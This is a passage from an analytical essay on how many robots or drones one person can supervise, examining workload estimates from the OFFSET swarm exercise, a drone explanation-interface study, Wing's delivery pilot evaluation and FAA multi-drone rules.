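A chest strap measured the commander's heart rate, breathing and posture. A microphone recorded speech, and a meter on the table measured noise. Every five seconds, an algorithm from Adams's research group used the previous 30 seconds of data to estimate cognitive, physical, speech and auditory workload. It combined these four estimates and visual workload, all weighted equally, into an overall score. A score of 60 or more meant overload, and 25 or less meant underload.

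When a component was missing, the researchers filled in its average from a model of someone supervising a single simulated aircraft:

overall score = 100 × (measured part + average for missing parts) ÷ 70.4

The divisor is the highest raw score in that model. Suppose the average for the missing parts is 8. The measured part must then reach 34.2 before the score counts as overload. If the commander suddenly has much more to look at and the true value of the missing parts rises to 12, overload should begin when the measured part reaches 30.2, but the algorithm will not register it until 34.2.

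The researchers could not measure visual workload on any shift because the headset had no eye tracker. This matters because the commander's job depends heavily on watching the display. One commander rated visual work as the largest contributor to their workload, at 35 percent. Speech data were also missing from several shifts, and the noise meter kept failing, so the researchers replaced the lost readings with random values around the average.

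### How "frequently" can mean 3 percent

Of the 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (3.1 percent) were in the overload range, although the paper's abstract says that the commanders crossed the overload threshold "frequently". The paper gives the share as 3.2 percent, apparently because it divides by the 11,804 normal estimates instead of the total. Adams gave the magazine IEEE Spectrum a figure of 3 percent.

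In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Adams says that commanders were overloaded "frequently, but just for a few minutes at a time". That description and the percentage can both be true, because the percentage measures time and "frequently" refers to how often commanders crossed into overload. At five seconds each, the 377 overload estimates amount to about 31 minutes in 17 hours. If each crossing lasted 30 seconds, there would have been about 63, or one every 16 minutes. The paper does not count the crossings, but it reports that eight of the 12 shifts had at least one.

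The longest overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds. Some periods were much busier than the 17-hour average. For example, during the first 35 minutes of the November 16 shift, 16 percent of the estimates were in the overload range.

The share of overload did not always rise with the number of robots. The table shows six of the 12 shifts, with percentages calculated from the paper's counts.

| Shift | Commander | Robots prepared | Estimates in overload |
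|---|---|---|---|
| November 11, 3 p.m. | 1 | 26 simulated | 9.5% |
| November 11, 4:30 p.m. | 2 | 26 simulated | 0% |
| November 13 | 1 | 74 real, 20 simulated | 2.2% |
| November 16 | 2 | 91 real, 30 simulated | 7.7% |
| November 17, 2 p.m. | 1 | 31 real | 0% |
| November 18, 1:30 p.m. | Both | 140 real, 50 simulated | 0% for commander 1; commander 2 not measured |

The shift with the highest share of overload used only 26 simulated robots and took place in a conference room. The next shift used the same number of robots, but with the other commander, and produced no overload. The estimates evidently depended on something other than the size of the swarm.

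### What the commanders were doing

Adams told IEEE Spectrum that the peaks came when commanders were generating several new tactics or checking which vehicles were available. The paper's minute-by-minute account of November 16 supports this.

Visitors watched the start of that shift, and the team wanted as many robots moving as possible. Commander 2 launched a prepared plan of eight plays at 10:00, and many robots soon blocked one another. A commander would normally give them time to clear the blockages, but commander 2 started creating new plays within minutes, and the workload estimates crossed the threshold. The estimates peaked at 10:07, when commander 2 was trying to work out which robots were still blocked and whether the returning ones had finished their tasks or been neutralized.

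The longest overload of the shift began at 10:43, after most of the visitors had left. It lasted more than three and a half minutes, while commander 2 tried to work out how many robots were still active and how many drones needed new batteries. The next prepared phase began just before 10:54. Creating extra plays for groups of seven drones then pushed the workload estimates over the threshold for another 30 seconds.

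Adams describes the same pattern in an interview for Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?* Workload spikes while a commander prepares a play and drops sharply once the play is issued. It hardly changes when the commander launches a finished mission plan, which takes only a button press.

The longest overload of the exercise came on November 17, when almost no real robots were operating. The communications network kept failing, so the team restarted the system with 30 simulated robots. Commander 2 was trying to issue plays while the system was still malfunctioning. Half an hour later, Commander 2 spent about eight minutes adding plays until more than 100 simulated robots had tasks. The workload estimates rose but mostly stayed in the normal range.

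Creating plays for a large swarm did not necessarily overload the commander. Simulated robots never blocked one another and always carried out their tasks, so the commander could rely on them. The worst periods came when the commander had to make new plans without knowing what the robots were doing or whether they would respond.

Commander 1 said much the same after the exercise, describing feeling "red lined" when he or she could not trust the software to choose the robots and had to pick them by hand for every play. In one shift, commander 1 had to launch only simulated drones from a list that also included real ones, knowing that a mistake could endanger people in the launch area. At another point, the robots' reported positions were at least half a minute old.

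### Whether the exercise refutes the replanning problem

The exercise shows that supervising more robots doesn't always mean more work. The commander could dispatch dozens of them with one button, and software handled most of what happened next.

The commander's experience with 100 robots is consistent with the idea that replanning, rather than the number of vehicles, overloads people. The prepared plan was easy to run, and workload rose when the commander had to add to it or repair it. Both activities that Adams named are part of replanning, because a commander has to know which robots are available before deciding whether the plan still holds.

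Delays also did less harm in the swarm. In the four-aircraft experiment, each aircraft had its own targets and deadlines, so an aircraft that circled unnoticed would miss them. At Fort Campbell, drones flew home when they finished a task, and ground robots waited where they were. Other robots could often do the next job. Commanders could usually choose when to create a play, and no software interrupted them every 30 seconds with a new schedule.

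Adams and colleagues don't report how long robots waited for a decision or how many opportunities the commanders missed. They say the commanders completed their missions but give no mission scores. A commander could therefore have had a normal workload while neglecting half the swarm, and the estimates would not show the neglect.

Both commanders said that talking to other people also added to their workload. One found it especially hard when a colleague switched rapidly between asking for information and giving new tasks. This kind of task switching, discussed earlier, might have raised the estimates even if the plan had stayed the same.

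### How much the result can support

"A single human" commanded the swarm, but several other people were needed to operate it. A colleague did part of the planning by telling the commander which mission plan and plays to issue. Other people ran the software that passed commands to the robots, watched for safety hazards and changed batteries. A human "medic" walked through the launch area with a device that revived the drones, and the experimenter passed on radio messages.

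Another OFFSET team divided the work differently, among five roles described in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023). One was a commander who revised the mission plan but did not command the swarm directly, and another was an operator who advised the commander on tactics. This arrangement might spare the operator some of the planning, but it requires a second person and more conversation.

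In the shifts that Adams and colleagues describe in detail, a lone commander had more than 100 robots on tasks at once only when the robots were simulated. Commander 2 used 103 different vehicles on November 16, but that was the total for a two-hour shift and included simulated vehicles. Two commanders ran the largest real swarm, on November 18, and divided the town between them.

Stress also distorted the workload estimates. Commander 2 rated their stress at 83.5 out of 100 during most of the visitors' stay on November 16. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that stress and fatigue raised the estimates of physical workload, which relied on heart rate and breathing. At 10:43 that day, the physical estimate was 62.8, although the commander was moving far too little to explain it. The overall estimate averaged 60.6 for that minute and would probably have fallen below the threshold with a realistic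 physical figure.

The missing visual data could have caused the algorithm to miss some overload, and stress could have caused it to report overload that wasn't there. It is impossible to tell which error was larger, so 3 percent is a rough figure. The commanders' own ratings were generally lower than the algorithm's estimates, but they don't settle the matter because the experimenter asked for them only about every ten minutes. A distraction also prevented a rating that was due near the start of one overloaded period on November 17.

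A more serious problem is that no commander repeated the same mission with fewer robots, or with a plan that never needed changing. The weather, equipment, mission and number of robots all varied between shifts. The two commanders were also developers with years of practice, and the authors belonged to the team that built the system. The exercise is good evidence that experts can command a large swarm under difficult conditions, but much weaker evidence about how an ordinary operator would cope, or how much of the workload came from replanning.

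### Explaining what drones decide for themselves

Even if software makes more of the changes to the plan, the operator has to understand them. A drone that suddenly descends may be searching more carefully or failing. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) studied whether drones on a search mission should explain such changes as they happen.

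In the first design, an explanation box appeared on the operator's screen whenever a drone changed its behavior. For example, the box might show that the drone had detected mist and was flying lower and slower to see better, along with its new height and speed. Twenty-six students watched recordings of simulated missions and described what they thought was happening. When several events happened at once, 83 percent of the students could not understand or check them all.

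Agrawal and Cleland-Huang then shortened the explanations and put the relevant video frames beside them. A detailed explanation now appeared only when the drone's confidence in its decision fell below a set level. Otherwise a colored border showed that the drone was acting on its own.

In the user study, the median workload was 66 and 72.5 in simpler scenarios, and 86 and 84.5 when several events coincided. These figures suggest that operators still have to keep up with the drones even when the drones make the decisions. They do not show that the explanations caused the extra work, because simultaneous events would be harder to follow without explanations too.

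Using the software's confidence to decide what to explain gives the operator less to read, but the software can be wrong even when its confidence is high. In one of the recordings, a drone mistook a ball for a person and began to track it. If a drone made a mistake like that with high confidence, the operator would see only the colored border and would have to discover the error from the video. It would be safer to base the level of detail partly on how much harm a mistake would do. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang similarly recommend giving priority to explaining behavior that could endanger the mission.

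### Delivery pilots with 25 or 100 drones

Delivery drones are a simpler case because their software normally handles the whole trip. Wing, a drone delivery company, worked with Oregon State University to test whether its pilots could supervise more drones. In *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) had pilots use Wing's own interface to supervise simulated deliveries around Dallas and Fort Worth.

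Each pilot completed two one-hour sessions. One had 25 to 30 drones in the air, flying from either 10 or 24 bases. The other had 80 to 100 drones and 24 bases. In both sessions, the pilots faced one approaching crewed aircraft, then two, and finally bad weather, when they were expected to pause operations.

Overall workload did not differ significantly between the conditions and generally stayed in the normal range. The pilots' situation awareness was good to very good. Adams and colleagues claim that these results "debunk" the theory that supervising more drones harms a pilot's performance.

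That claim is too strong. Only six pilots provided data with the larger fleet, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Every pilot supervised the larger fleet after the smaller one, so practice may have offset the extra difficulty. The aircraft encounters and bad weather also differed between sessions.

The result is still plausible, because the extra drones gave the pilots few new decisions to make. The simulator assigned the deliveries, and the pilots didn't have to rearrange them. A pilot who saw bad weather could pause the whole operation, whether it involved 25 drones or 100. The fan-out formula also predicts this result for vehicles that rarely need help. The pilots did change how often they interacted with the displays when unexpected events occurred.

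A harder test would give pilots the same fleet but make them reassign deliveries as bases closed or drones failed. Adams and colleagues planned a second phase to study conditions they expected to affect performance, such as the size and geography of the area. They had predicted from the start that the number of drones would make little difference.

### Rules and practice in 2026

The American limit of one small drone per person still applies unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants a waiver. Small civil drones come under *Part 107* (2016), available in the eCFR, the government's online text of the regulations. Rupprecht Law's *Section 107.35 Operation of multiple small unmanned aircraft* quotes the relevant section, which covers the person at the controls, the pilot in charge and any visual observer.

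A proposed rule called Part 108 would create a regular system for flying drones beyond the operator's sight. According to FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*, the FAA would judge plans to fly multiple drones case by case rather than set the same limit for everyone, and companies with larger fleets could need a certificate with stricter requirements.

The FAA's *Fact Sheet BVLOS* describes a new job for companies with that certificate. A "flight coordinator" would oversee the aircraft and step in if necessary to keep conditions safe, but would not need a pilot's certificate. The regulation therefore describes a supervisory control job, in which the timing and difficulty of interventions matter more than skill at flying.

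The FAA published the proposal in August 2025 and has until December 7, 2026 to issue the final rule. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reports that the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs has been reviewing the final version since July 10.

Wing's pilots were already supervising several drones at once when Adams and colleagues designed their evaluation in late 2023 and early 2024, although they had fewer drones and a smaller area than in the simulation. Adams said in her interview that delivery companies wanted one person to be responsible for 100 or more drones, but that this was not yet happening. Current figures for individual companies are hard to find, so it is unclear how close any of them has come.

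New measurements of workload are also scarce. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) examines how changes in swarm size affect workload, which the OFFSET exercise could not isolate because so much else changed at the same time. The 2026 convoy protection experiment described earlier gave each person only three drones. A regulator judging proposals case by case would learn most from data on a large fleet whose plan repeatedly fails, including how long each drone waits for a decision.
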